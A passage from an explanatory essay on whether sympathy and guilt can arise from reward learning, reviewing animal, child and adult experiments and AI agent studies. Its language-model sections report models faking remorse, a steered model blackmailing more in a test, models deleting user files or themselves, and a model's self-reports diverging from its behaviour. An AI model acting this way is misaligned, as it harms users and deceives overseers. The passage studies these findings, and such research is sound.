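These results show that an agent can gain by punishing itself, which supports the idea that evolution could have built a guilt penalty into animals. But Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?* notes that the simulations model only whether guilt spreads once some agents have it, not how it first appears. The agents also acquire guilt by copying a complete strategy that already includes it, rather than by learning it from rewards.

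Signs of guilt must also be hard to fake. The philosopher Sarita Rosenstock told Science News that a chatbot loses basically nothing by saying sorry, so an AI system with bad aims could fake remorse and then offend again.

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) found that language models' apologies are a poor guide to what the models do next. They told pairs of identical models how a previous round of a similar game had ended, let them apologise, and then asked for their next move. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its partner had betrayed it, yet went on defecting even when its partner cooperated. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even after both sides had cooperated. In another experiment, models could also take over part of their partner's penalty. After one side had betrayed the other, apologies with this compensation led to cooperation between copies of GPT-5.5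 and between copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not between copies of the other two models. Compensation makes an apology more convincing, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will change its behaviour.

### What a fair test would need

In most of these experiments, the designer wrote concern for others into the agent's reward or strategy. These experiments show what guilt and sympathy would do for an agent that had them, and how strong they would need to be, but not that either emerges from an agent's own pleasures and pains.

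The selfish agents provide the only direct evidence on whether care for others can emerge, and they did not help their partners. This counts against the simplest claim, that an agent will care about others once it can see what they need. It is weaker evidence against self-to-other generalisation, because Yoshida and Man's agents received the partner's energy level through a separate input, which gave them little basis for generalising from their own energy to the partner's.

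In a fair test, the agent's reward would come only from its own body. It would see its own body and its neighbour's through the same camera, so it could discover how similar they are. It would have episodic memory, a reward model and the ability to plan. It would also have to keep learning from what it saw happen to others, because a designer who blocked that learning would be artificially preserving its sympathy.

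Researchers could then give this agent a choice between lever A, which shocks its neighbour, and lever B, which doesn't. The neighbour should be about to leave for good, so that sparing it can't benefit the agent later. If the agent chose B, they could offer it a shutter to see whether it preferred to look away. They could compare agents that had felt the shock themselves with agents that hadn't, because generalisation from one's own pain should work only in the first group. They would also need to repeat the test after the agent had watched thousands of shocks that didn't hurt it, to see whether the effect lasts.

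To test for guilt, researchers could let the agent press A on purpose or knock against it by accident, and later let the agent share food in private with either its victim or a bystander. If the agent gave more to the victim than to the bystander, and more after deliberate harm than after accidental harm, this would be hard to explain as fear, provided that nobody had ever rewarded the agent for making amends.

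A separate experiment could test whether evolution would make agents' rewards depend on others' welfare, which learning does not do. Researchers could start with selfish agents, let their reward functions mutate, and examine the reward functions of the survivors.

### Language models

Language models are a poor test of whether guilt can emerge from pleasure and pain, because they learn about guilt mostly from text. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with 171 different emotions, including guilt, remorse and sympathy, and found a pattern of internal activity for each one. Such patterns affect behaviour. For example, strengthening the one for desperation raised the model's rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 22% to 72%. But the patterns seem to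 come largely from human writing, and they track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whether it belongs to the model, the user or a fictional character. The model also uses almost unrelated patterns for the current speaker's emotions and the other person's, so it doesn't have a single code for emotions shared between self and other. Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that the model feels anything.

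The pain direction in *The Pain Axis* fits self-to-other generalisation even less well, because it responds to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering. Strengthening it also made some models choose to delete a user's photos, another model or themselves in 51–94% of trials, compared with 0–5% normally. According to *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), one of these models never mentioned pain when researchers asked about its state in 1,212 such trials, so its behaviour and its reports support different conclusions. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that evidence of a system's own emotions would have to reflect its own history, and not just the emotion concepts in its training text. For guilt, researchers could look for a state that appears after the model has harmed someone, persists while it works on something else and fades once it has repaired the damage.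 The state should not appear when the model only reads about someone else doing the same harm.

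## Evidence on sympathy: first-hand pain, helping and escape

Nobody programmed rats or people to care about others, so experiments on them can show where sympathy comes from when it isn't designed. If it comes from one's own pain, as Bain and Millidge propose, individuals who have never felt a particular kind of pain should respond weakly when others feel it. Even a strong response may be only personal distress. One way to test for this is to offer an easy escape and see whether the individual still helps.

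### Rats that know what a shock feels like

Church (1959), in *Emotional reactions of rats to the pain of others*, measured how much rats slowed their lever-pressing while another rat was in pain. At first, any slowing soon wore off. Church then gave some rats six one-second shocks, each after another rat had been getting shocks for 30 seconds. Afterwards, these rats slowed down a lot when another rat was in pain. Rats whose shocks were unrelated to another rat's pain slowed down less, and rats that got no shocks did not slow down.

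Popular accounts often describe Church's experiment differently. In National Geographic's *Empathic rats spring each other from jail*, pressing the lever shocks the second rat, and the first rat gives up its food to avoid causing harm. Church mentions no connection between the lever and the shock in his abstract, and he treated the slower pressing as a measure of anxiety.

The trained rats' reaction also faded, although Church could still detect it after ten days. Byrnes's argument about unlearning predicts this, because the trained rats no longer felt pain after the other rat did. In Watanabe and Ono (1986), every pigeon worked less for food while its neighbour was getting shocks, but this effect also shrank with repetition.

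Church's rats had learned that another's pain was a warning, much as they might have learned to fear a buzzer. In *Experience Modulates Vicarious Freezing in Rats*, Atsak, Orre and colleagues (2011) tested rats that had not been taught this link. They gave some female rats four shocks, each rat alone in a box, and a reminder shock the next day. A day later, in a different box, each of these rats watched through a perforated screen while a cagemate got five shocks. The experienced rats froze much more than rats that had never been shocked, whose freezing did not rise significantly. Equipment noise can't explain this, because experienced rats froze less when the equipment ran but a plastic floor protected their cagemates.

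Later experiments qualify the result. *Bidirectional cingulate-dependent danger information transfer across rats* used male rats and nearly double the current. Nine observers that had never been shocked also froze, from the third shock onwards, though less than experienced observers did. *Empathic Fear Responses in Mice Are Triggered by Recognition* reports freezing only in mice that had felt shocks, but notes that another research group saw it in inexperienced mice when the shocks were stronger and more frequent. Having felt a shock therefore makes rodents more sensitive to another's, but they can respond without that experience.

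Atsak and colleagues point out that even their "inexperienced" rats had been through other stressful events, including a flight from the United States, and had probably squeaked and tried to run away during them. The rats may have learned something about distress from these events.

### What the experience teaches

Atsak and colleagues suggest that a rat learns to link squeaks with pain because it hears itself squeak when a shock hurts it, so another rat's squeak later brings back part of the experience. Bain's account of sympathy as revived memory is much the same.

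Packheiser, Soyman and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Audible pain squeaks can mediate emotional contagion across pre-exposed rats*. All 19 rats that got shocks squeaked at every one, and those that were recorded squeaked only during the one-second shock. Later, recorded squeaks made rats that had already experienced shocks give more ultrasonic distress calls than a scrambled version of the sound did, as the theory predicts. But these rats froze about as much at the scrambled sound as at the squeaks, which suggests that the earlier shocks had simply made them jumpier.

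To separate the two explanations, Packheiser and colleagues used a laser or a very weak shock that caused little or no squeaking, and played a recorded squeak either at the same moment or at another time. The timing made no difference, but the rats' later fear was weaker than after ordinary shocks, so the test was inconclusive. They suggest temporarily deafening rats during shocks. They also describe better evidence from an earlier experiment on silence. Rats that had frozen after their own shocks later became afraid when they heard another rat stop moving, but rats that had been unable to freeze did not.

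If this is all that rats learn, their reaction isn't sympathy. A squeak would frighten them the way a bell made Pavlov's dogs salivate, and a rat that couldn't hear the squeaks would have no reason to care. Millidge's theory also requires a shared representation of one's own pain and another's.

There is some evidence of a link between a rat's own pain and its response to another rat's pain in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain. Some neurons there respond both when a rat is in pain and when it sees another rat in pain. In the experiments with stronger shocks, observers froze 84% of the time while another rat got shocks, but only 30% after researchers had temporarily switched off this region. However, rats don't respond equally to the two kinds of pain. In *Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress*, rats were less willing to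 press a lever when a sound signalled a shock to another rat, but they refused much more often when it signalled a shock to themselves.

### Experience and the choice of lever

A rat gives up little by freezing, but changing levers can mean less food or more effort. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues gave 24 rats four shocks each before letting them choose between two levers. Nine of these rats then clearly shifted their choices away from the lever that shocked their neighbour, compared with only two of 14 rats that had not been shocked themselves. But the two groups differed significantly only in the first of the three sessions, so the evidence that having been shocked makes a difference is weaker here than for freezing.

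In another group, the neighbours got the same sequence of shocks whichever lever the rat pressed, and no rat clearly switched levers. So the rats that did switch had learned that their own act hurt the neighbour, and weren't just reacting to an unpleasant noise. Most of the switching came in the first session, when the neighbour's pain was still a surprise, which fits learning from prediction errors.

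Rolls's claim that emotion weakens as behaviour becomes habitual also has some support. Rats with about 480 extra trials of practice showed no significant change in lever preference as a group when their preferred lever began to shock a neighbour. But habits are hard to change for any reason, so this doesn't show that the rats felt less.

In an experiment published in 1964, Jules Masserman and colleagues found that most of their rhesus monkeys would go hungry rather than pull a chain that brought food but shocked another monkey. One went without food for twelve days. According to SHiPS Education's *The EVOLUTION of MORALITY*, monkeys that had felt the shock themselves were more likely to go hungry.

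### People who have never felt pain

A rare inherited condition called congenital insensitivity to pain allows a stronger test, because people who have it have felt little or no physical pain. Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues studied them in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). The patients knew as well as other people how painful imaginary injuries would be, and they were about as likely to see pain in a face. But when they watched videos of injuries in which the victim showed no sign of pain, they rated the pain lower and reacted with less aversion than other people did.

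A face shows that someone is suffering, and the patients could respond to that without having felt pain themselves. This fits Blair's proposal that a distressed face is unpleasant to see from birth. Without a visible face, an observer has to work out what an injury would feel like, as Smith's man does when he imagines himself on the rack, and having felt pain seems to help.

Danziger's team later scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 other people as they watched videos of injuries and pained faces. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that both groups showed activity in the insula and the mid-cingulate cortex, regions that scientists associate with pain. In Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*, Danziger said he had expected "a huge difference between the two groups".

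Overlapping brain activity is weak evidence that people feel others' pain as their own, because the same regions can be active without any pain. Health Imaging describes a study in which Tim Salomons and colleagues applied stimuli that would normally hurt to the hands of two people who can't feel pain. Both showed normal activity throughout the brain's "pain matrix" but reported no pain. These regions may respond to anything important or unpleasant.

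Danziger's patients still had unpleasant feelings to generalise from. They had presumably felt grief and rejection, and his team suggests they drew on this kind of pain. Self-to-other generalisation could therefore still hold in a broader form, in which people generalise from how bad a state feels rather than from the specific sensation. The patients may also have worked harder to understand others. Among the patients, but not the comparison group, more empathic people showed more activity in brain regions used to take another's perspective.

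### Dulling one's own pain

The patients had a lifetime to develop other ways of understanding pain, so it is useful to reduce pain temporarily in people who normally feel it. Markus Rütgen, Claus Lamm and colleagues did this in 2015 with 102 volunteers. They gave about half the volunteers a placebo pill and told them it was an effective painkiller. These people felt less pain from shocks to their own hand. They also rated another person's pain lower and found it less unpleasant to watch. Activity in the insula and mid-cingulate cortex fell both when they felt pain themselves and when they watched the other person in pain.

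In a second experiment, 50 people took the placebo, and some of them then took naltrexone, which blocks the brain's natural painkillers. Naltrexone blocked the placebo's effects on both people's own pain and their empathy. This is better evidence than brain scans alone, because the researchers changed one thing and both responses changed. But the placebo might have made people less sensitive to anything unpleasant. In a follow-up study in 2021, Rütgen's group found that the placebo also dulled people's reactions to unpleasant touch, whether it happened to them or to someone else, but that naltrexone did not reverse this. So the placebo seems to have both a general effect and one specific to pain.

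*Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* reports a test of whether people imagine another person's pain in the matching part of their own body. The researchers put a placebo gel on the right hands of 45 people and showed them pictures of painful things happening to left or right hands. The gel reduced pain in their own right hands, but injuries to right hands did not seem less painful to them than injuries to left hands. Since everyone had the gel, the experiment could not detect an equal drop in empathy for both hands, so it doesn't contradict the 2015 result. The finding suggests that observers' own response reflects how bad the pain is, but not where it is. This is enough for Millidge's theory, since a reward model estimates only how good or bad a situation is.

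*Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* reports a similar result. When hypnosis reduced people's own pain, their brains also responded less to pictures of others' pain.

In ordinary people, the response to another's pain depends partly on the same processes as the response to their own. But Danziger's patients show that sympathy can develop without physical pain. None of these experiments explains why the response lasts. Church's rats suggest that a purely learned reaction fades, as sympathy did in the agent that learned to separate its own pain from its neighbour's.

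### Why a reward learner might look away

If another person's suffering is unpleasant to think about, a reward learner can get relief by helping or by thinking about something else. Byrnes concedes in *Social drives 1* that Sympathy Reward motivates people to ignore suffering as well as to reduce it.

Suppose the agent's neighbour has caught its foot in the bars of its cage and will be stuck for ten moments. Each moment the agent thinks about this gives it 0.6 units of pain. Freeing the neighbour at once takes effort equivalent to 2 units of pain, and turning away is equivalent to 0.1 units.

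| What the agent does | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Keeps watching | 10 × (−0.6) = −6 |
| Frees the neighbour | −2 |
| Turns away and forgets | −0.1 |
| Turns away, but thinks of the neighbour in four of the ten moments | −0.1 − 4 × 0.6 = −2.5 |

An agent will help its neighbour if it can't turn away, but will turn away and forget if it can. It can learn to ignore its neighbour without planning to. Suppose its attention wanders by chance when it expects a reward of −0.6. It gets 0 instead, so the prediction error is +0.6, and its attention becomes more likely to wander next time.

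Byrnes thinks people also avoid the unpleasantness by changing how they see the sufferer. They may persuade themselves that the person is an enemy, unimportant, not quite human or actually fine. He then has to explain why anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that people enjoy imagining others admiring their compassion, that anxiety draws their attention back, and that love and a general interest in other people also contribute. The last row of the table shows how anxiety could work, with turning away being worse than helping if thoughts of the neighbour keep returning.

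Charitable giving suggests that people's concern depends heavily on how vividly they picture a victim. *The Benefits and Costs of Empathy in Moral Decision Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kogut and Ritov asked people to help pay for a life-saving drug. People offered about the same amount for one child as for eight, but they gave far more for the one child when they learned the child's name and age and saw a picture. If their concern simply followed how much suffering they believed there was, they would have given more to save eight children. Similarly, in 2015, a photograph of a Syrian boy lying dead on a Turkish beach moved people more than reports of hundreds of thousands of deaths had.

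### Helping when it is easy to leave

The American psychologist Daniel Batson varied how easily people could escape watching someone suffer, in order to separate sympathy from personal distress. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 1981, 44 women each watched another student, Elaine, apparently getting electric shocks. Elaine was an actress on videotape. After two rounds of shocks, she said that a childhood accident with an electric fence had left her especially afraid of shocks, and the experimenter asked the participant whether she would take Elaine's place. Some participants knew that they could leave if they refused, while others would have to keep watching.

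Batson's team varied sympathy by telling each participant that Elaine's interests and values were either very similar to her own or very different. In a second experiment, they gave 48 women a placebo pill. They told some that it would make them feel warm and sensitive, so that they would attribute their sympathy to the pill and think Elaine had mainly made them uneasy. They told the others that it would cause uneasiness, so that they would think their response to Elaine was mainly sympathy.

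| Participants who offered to take Elaine's place | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |
| Mainly felt distress | 33% | 75% |
| Mainly felt sympathy | 83% | 58% |

Women with little sympathy mostly left when they could and helped when they couldn't, much like the agent in the earlier calculation. Women with more sympathy usually helped even when leaving was easy. Each percentage comes from only 11 or 12 people, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 18% and 91% is unlikely to be.

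However, sympathetic people may expect to keep thinking about Elaine after they leave the room, in which case helping may still be the easiest way to relieve their own distress. Stocks, Lishner and Decker tested this in 2009 by leading some participants to believe that they would soon forget about a person in need. Those who felt sympathy still helped. This result is the best answer to the objection, provided that they really believed they would forget.

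Sympathetic people might also have helped because they would have felt guilty if they hadn't. In studies published in 1988, Batson's group gave some people a good excuse not to help by telling them that most others had refused. The excuse made people with little sympathy less likely to help, but it had much less effect on those with more. This also counts against the idea that sympathetic people help mainly to avoid imagined disapproval, since others are unlikely to blame them for refusing when most people did.

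Robert Cialdini and colleagues raised a different objection in 1997. People feel more sympathy for those who are close to them, and they may also see part of themselves in those people. Helping them would then partly be helping oneself. Cialdini's group found that this sense of overlap predicted willingness to help better than sympathy did. Batson's group replied with experiments in which sympathy led to helping without any sign that people saw themselves in the victim. *The Benefits and Costs of Empathy in Moral Decision Making* still describes the debate between selfish and altruistic explanations as open.

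Sympathy also has limits. When Batson's team told participants in 1983 that the shocks would be clearly painful, even those who had reported more sympathy than distress often left if they could. Their sympathy may still have been real. Suppose a participant's sympathy gives sparing Elaine a value of 1, and ending the participant's own distress adds 1.5 if she can't leave. If the shocks are mild and taking them has a value of -0.8, she will help either way. If taking them has a value of -2, she will help only when she can't leave, because sympathy alone isn't enough. Hernandez-Lallement's rats similarly stopped protecting their neighbour when doing so meant losing two of three pellets.

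### Trapped rats

In 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason tested whether rats would free a trapped cagemate. They shut one rat in a narrow tube with a door that only a rat outside could open, and let its cagemate roam around the tube for an hour a day. Without training, 23 of 30 free rats learned to open the door regularly over twelve days, compared with 5 of 40 rats whose tube was empty or held a toy rat, or whose companion was not trapped. When a second tube held chocolate, the free rats opened both and usually left some chocolate for the other rat.

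According to the University of Chicago's *Helping your fellow rat*, the free rats were more agitated when their cagemate was in the tube than when the tube was empty, so they may have opened the door to calm themselves. They may also have wanted company. Ben-Ami Bartal's team had tried to rule out that second motive by having the door release the trapped rat into a separate area, and the free rats still opened it. But these rats had already learned to open doors. Alan Silberberg and colleagues reported in 2014 that rats that started with a separate area did not learn to release their partners until doing so brought them together.

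Wanting company is a less complete explanation for the results of other experiments. *The Benefits and Costs of Empathy in Moral Decision Making* describes a study by Sato and colleagues (2015), in which rats learned to open a door for a cagemate that was struggling in a pool of water. They did not open it when the cagemate was not in distress. Rats that had been in the water themselves learned faster, which is another sign that first-hand experience helps.

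In a 2016 study, Ben-Ami Bartal's team gave rats midazolam, an anti-anxiety drug, to test whether distress drives helping. The drugged rats rarely freed their cagemates but still opened a tube that held chocolate, so they weren't just too sleepy or clumsy to open the door. A rat apparently has to be somewhat upset before it helps. But too much distress seems to interfere with helping, because the rats with the largest rise in a stress hormone helped least. Similarly, in a 1960s experiment, rats that could press a bar to stop another rat's shocks showed clear signs of fear but didn't press it.

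The drug study doesn't show whether the rats were motivated by sympathy or personal distress. A drug that removes distress would remove the motive of a rat that wants to feel calm. But if concern for another is itself unpleasant, the drug could remove that concern too.

Joana Carvalheiro and colleagues came closer to Batson's test in 2019. They added a dark compartment, where rats like to be, so that the free rat could get away from its trapped cagemate. All but one of the rats with this escape route still learned to open the tube, although they took longer than rats that couldn't get away. The delay suggests that personal distress played a part, or just that the dark compartment was attractive. Since the rats came back and opened the tube, relief from the sight of a trapped rat was not their only motive, though they might still have wanted company.

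In 2014, Ben-Ami Bartal's group found that rats freed strangers of their own strain but not strangers of another strain, unless they had lived with a rat of that strain. Rats raised from birth with another strain helped strangers of that strain as adults, but not strangers of their own. If sympathy depended only on how much another resembles oneself, they should have done the opposite. This result fits Darwin's emphasis on love and community better than Millidge's emphasis on similarity, and it suggests that rats learn whom to care about from the rats they live with.

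### Whether concern for others is selfish

If a rat or a person helps even when escape is easy, a sceptic can still say that they did it for the satisfaction of seeing the other safe. The English clergyman Joseph Butler answered this argument in a sermon published in 1726. He pointed out that people get satisfaction from another's good only if they already care about it. Someone who doesn't care whether a sick neighbour recovers will get no pleasure from hearing that she has. The pleasure depends on an existing desire for her recovery, so it can't be what that desire was for.

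Butler's argument has two weaknesses. First, some pleasures don't depend on an earlier desire. A baby can enjoy sugar the first time it tastes it, and if Byrnes is right, an innate circuit could make a friend's happiness pleasant in the same way. A person might then learn to make friends happy for the sake of the pleasure. Second, as Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson pointed out in *Unto Others* (1998), a desire can come before a pleasure and still be a means to it. Someone might want her neighbour to recover only because she expects to enjoy the news.

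A more recent theory defines desire in terms of reward. Timothy Schroeder proposed it in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and developed it with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). They hold that to want something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, so that thinking of it or perceiving it helps produce the signal the brain learns from. Like Rolls, they use "reward" for the thing itself rather than the signal. In their theory, desire normally causes pleasure and the urge to act, but neither defines it.

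Under the theory, agents that behave in the same way can be averse to different things. An agent that fears the keeper avoids shocking its neighbour only because the shock predicts punishment. The neighbour's pain has a low learned value but doesn't itself affect the reward signal, so the agent isn't averse to the pain for its own sake. An agent whose reward signal drops when it hears a cry is averse to the noise. An agent whose signal drops whenever it believes that its neighbour is in pain, even if it hears nothing, is averse to the pain itself.

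This also deals with Butler's first difficulty. On the reward theory, a baby that responds to sugar as a reward already wants a sweet taste for its own sake. That desire is about the baby's own sensation, while a desire for a friend to be happy is about the friend, even though satisfying either one produces pleasure.

Learning from reward doesn't make an agent selfish, any more than a person is selfish because her brain produces her desires. The sceptic may object that the agent really wants the reward signal and cares about its neighbour only as a way of getting it. But, as Byrnes argues, an agent can want something without knowing that reward signals exist.

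An agent that looks away is a harder problem. Suppose it can take a pill, much like the shutter in the earlier example, that makes it believe its neighbour is safe whatever happens.

- If the agent predicts its own future reward signals, it takes the pill and presses lever A, which brings more food but shocks its neighbour.
- If it applies its present reward model to what it imagines happening, it counts the shock even though it will never know about it. It therefore presses the harmless lever B.

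According to the reward theory, both agents want their neighbour to be safe because believing that the neighbour is in pain lowers their reward signal. But the first agent treats its concern as a discomfort to get rid of, so it seems fair to call it selfish. The second acts for its neighbour's safety even when it has nothing to gain. The reward theory can therefore explain how a reward learner can want another's good for its own sake, but whether the learner acts on that desire or just manages its own feelings depends on how it plans. The participants who expected to forget the person in need, and helped anyway, behaved like the second agent.

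## Evidence on guilt: punishment, harm or disapproval

Someone who harms another person may also face punishment and disapproval. Guilt could be a response to the harm, the punishment or the disapproval. To find out which, researchers need situations where one occurs without the others.

If guilt is a learned fear of punishment, as Eysenck thought, people who learn quickly from punishment should feel the most guilt. If it is a response to harm, it should increase with the victim's suffering and with the offender's part in causing it. If it comes from losing others' regard, as Byrnes's Approval Reward implies, blame should affect guilt most, and people who are blamed should feel guilty even if they have done nothing wrong.

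| What happened | If guilt comes from past punishment | If guilt comes from harm | If guilt comes from disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone secretly eats a food that their parents used to scold them for eating | Guilt | No guilt | Guilt only if they imagine being judged |
| Someone secretly harms a stranger in a way that nobody has ever punished | No guilt | Guilt | Guilt only if they imagine being judged |
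| Friends blame someone for harm that another person caused | Guilt if blame used to lead to punishment | No guilt | Guilt |

### Fear learning at three and crime at twenty-three

*Association of Poor Childhood Fear Conditioning and Adult Crime* (Gao, Raine and colleagues, 2010) used data on 1,795 children from two towns in Mauritius. At age three, each child heard a series of high and low tones. A loud, unpleasant recording of static and jangling metal in a tin can usually came with the high tone and never with the low one. Sensors on the child's fingers measured sweating, which would increase at the high tone if the child had learned to fear it.

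Twenty years later, court records showed that 137 of the children had convictions for property, drug, violent or serious driving offences. Gao and colleagues compared each of them with two people who had no convictions but were of the same sex and ethnicity and had similar disadvantages in childhood. At age three, the 274 people in the comparison group had sweated more at the high tone than at the low one, a modest effect of 0.35 standard deviations. The future offenders had shown no such difference.

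This fits Eysenck's theory that children who learn fear poorly acquire a weak conscience. Because the fear test came long before the convictions, a life of crime can't have caused the poor learning. But the researchers did not measure guilt. Someone who learns fear poorly may break the law because they don't fear the police, and still feel guilty about harming the victim. The noise also came regardless of what the child did, so the test didn't measure how well children learn to fear their own acts.

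Something else may also have caused both the poor fear learning and the crime. Sterzer points out in *Born to Be Criminal?* (2010) that the study did not systematically assess nutrition, parenting style or the mother's stress during the child's infancy. The link is also too weak to predict whether any one child will become a criminal. Gao told ABC News (*'Fearless' 3-Year-Olds Might Be Tomorrow's Criminals*, 2009) that not all children who condition poorly become criminals and that not all criminals had conditioned poorly.

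Testing Eysenck's prediction about the child who grows up among thieves would be more informative. In such families, good fear learning should lead to more crime, or at least not prevent it. Gao and colleagues matched their groups for disadvantages such as poverty-related overcrowding and parents' lack of education, but did not test whether the effect reverses when parents approve of crime.

### A broken toy

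The psychologist Grazyna Kochanska has measured guilt more directly. *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation* (Kochanska and Aksan, 2006) reviews three long-term studies of about 100 families each. In their main test of guilt, a woman the child knows hands the child an object, says it is special to her and gets the child to promise to be careful. The researchers have rigged the object, so it soon falls apart. The woman expresses mild regret, waits for a minute and asks what happened. She then leaves the room briefly and returns with an intact copy to reassure the child. Observers record whether the child looks away, tenses up, confesses, apologises or accepts blame.

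Toddlers who were fearful in unfamiliar situations showed more guilt in this test, while children whose mothers relied on power to discipline them showed less. Each factor predicted later guilt independently of the other, even after the researchers accounted for the child's earlier guilt.

If guilt is a learned fear, we would expect its link with fearfulness but not its link with power, because harsher punishment should teach a child a stronger fear. Kochanska and Aksan think that forceful discipline makes children angry at the parent, so they blame someone else for what went wrong. A defender of Eysenck could answer that these children had learned to fear their mother instead of the misdeed, as Blair suggested about children whose parents hit them. They would then have stayed calm because the woman with the broken toy wasn't their mother. This answer is consistent with guilt being a learned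 fear, but it implies that harsh punishment is a poor way to teach guilt.

The test may also fail to distinguish guilt from fear, since a fearful child might look away and tense up simply because something has broken and an adult is waiting. The child has done nothing wrong, so the test measures how children react when they seem to have caused damage by accident. Kochanska and Aksan themselves consider it premature to separate guilt from shame in children this young, who tend to show a mixture of bad feelings.

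### More than one way to acquire a conscience

Fearless children can also develop a conscience. *Multiple Pathways to Conscience for Children With Different Temperaments* (Kochanska, 1997) assessed 103 children at age two or three and most of them again at four and five. Fearful children had a stronger conscience at four if their mothers had disciplined them gently. Gentle discipline mattered less for fearless children, who had a stronger conscience at both four and five if they were securely attached to their mothers and their mothers responded to their needs.

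Kochanska suggests that a mild rebuke makes a fearful child just uneasy enough to learn from it, but hardly affects a fearless one. Suppose taking a cookie is worth 0.5 to either child. A gentle scolding is worth −1 to the fearful child, so the total is −0.5 and the child leaves the cookie alone. The same scolding is worth only −0.2 to the fearless child, so the total is 0.3 and the child takes the cookie. The parent could scold the fearless child much harder, but that might make the child resentful. But if the fearless child is close to the parent, and disappointing the parent is worth another −0.4, the total falls to −0.1 and the child leaves the cookie alone.

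Later studies partly confirmed this pattern. *Temperament as a moderator of pathways to conscience in children* (Fowles and Kochanska, 2000) measured fearfulness in the same children by their sweating in response to emotional events, and found similar results. *Children's Fearfulness as a Moderator of Parenting in Early Socialization* (Kochanska, Aksan and Joy, 2007) studied two more groups, of 106 and 102 families. In both, a good relationship with the mother predicted better moral development in relatively fearless children. The relationship with the father did not show this pattern, and the pattern appeared only when temperament and parenting were measured in the child's second year.

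*Psychopathic Traits in Childhood*, a more recent study, found that parental warmth predicted a stronger conscience a year later, which in turn predicted fewer psychopathic traits. These indirect effects held at every level of fearlessness. So warmth seems to matter for most children, and the two routes to conscience may be less separate than Kochanska's results suggest.

The studies of different routes to conscience mostly measured whether children followed rules when nobody was watching, which they can do without feeling guilt. The studies also don't show why a close relationship helps. A child might want a parent's approval, feel sorry for a parent who is upset, or have adopted the parent's standards out of love, as Rawls thought. Still, these results count against the idea that everyone acquires a conscience through fear. Learning by punishment is probably one route among several, and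 it seems to work best when the punishment is mild and the child is easily frightened.

### Pointing to the victim

Martin Hoffman, whose review Blair and Morton cited, distinguished parents who rely on force or threats from parents who point out the harm the child has done, which he called induction. A parent might say, "Look, he's crying because you pushed him." In *From Discipline to Internalization* (2000), Hoffman argues that guilt begins in discipline encounters, especially those in which the child has harmed someone. Discipline encounters are frequent. In his 1963 study of preschoolers, parents needed two or three attempts on average to change a child's behavior, although one needed 17, and the children complied more than 80% of the time.

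Since most children end up complying, what they learn may depend more on how the parent gets them to comply than on whether they do. In the two-lever example, the keeper could say, "Your neighbour is crying because you pressed lever A." This helps the agent connect the cry to its own act without adding a new punishment. Lever A then loses value, but only if the agent already finds the cry unpleasant. This kind of explanation, called induction, can therefore produce guilt only in a child who already minds the victim's distress or the parent's opinion.

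Kochanska and Aksan report that gentle discipline based on induction (explaining to children how their actions affect others) is associated with greater willingness to cooperate, while forceful discipline is associated with less guilt. This favours harm over punishment as the source of guilt, but it doesn't rule out disapproval, because a parent who points out a victim usually sounds disappointed as well.

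It is also hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the parents. *Fearlessness as an Underlying Mechanism Leading to Conduct Problems* supports a model in which fearless children provoke harsher and less positive parenting, which then makes their behaviour worse. A child who feels little guilt may therefore provoke some of the harsh discipline. In their study of rule-following, Kochanska's team found that forceful discipline predicted worse conduct even after they took children's defiance into account. But they did not assign parents to a type of discipline, so other differences between the families may explain part of the result.

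### Being the one who chose

Experiments on adults can control who causes the harm. In *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, Gädeke, Willems and colleagues (2026) paired each participant with a partner and had them play an icebreaker game so that they would like each other. As in the data that Mehta and Shah reanalysed, participants then chose between a safe payment and a lottery, for themselves or for both people. In some rounds the partner seemed to choose, but a computer program made those choices. When either of them chose the lottery, each person had a separate 50% chance of the better result. Participants rated their own happiness every two rounds.

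Participants were less happy after the partner got the worse result, and the drop was larger when they had chosen the lottery themselves. This extra drop appeared in a group of 40 people and in a group of 44 whose brains the researchers scanned. It appeared whether the participant had won or lost, with effects between 0.40 and 0.56 standard deviations. When the partner got the better result, it made no difference who had chosen. Mehta and Shah's earlier estimate of the extra drop was too imprecise to show that it existed.

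Fear of losing money can't explain the extra drop, because the partner's bad luck cost the participant nothing. The result fits the idea that people compare what happened with what they could have done, since participants who chose the lottery could have chosen the safe payment. But the partner could also blame them for that choice, and Gädeke and colleagues did not ask which emotion participants felt, so some of the unhappiness may have been embarrassment.

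The data also link guilt to prediction errors. Gädeke and colleagues compared formulas for predicting each person's happiness. A formula using only the participant's own expectations and results explained 33% of the variation in the first group and 37% in the second. Adding the partner's prediction errors, weighted separately depending on who had chosen, raised these figures to 37% and 43%. The weight tended to be larger when the participant had chosen, but the difference was statistically significant only in the first group.

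Feeling worse did not clearly make people more careful. The first group took slightly fewer risks by some measures when choosing for two, but the second group did not. If guilt works as a learning signal, we might expect people to avoid the lottery more for a partner's sake than for their own. But participants may have decided the lottery was still a good bet for the partner.

### Guilt and shame

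*From cognition to compensation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment meant to separate guilt from shame, which would help distinguish a response to harm from a response to disapproval. A participant and three other players each judged whether a picture contained more or fewer than 20 dots. If any of them was wrong, a fifth person was supposed to get an electric shock at one of four strengths, which each participant had felt beforehand. Every picture actually had exactly 20 dots, so the researchers could decide who was wrong.

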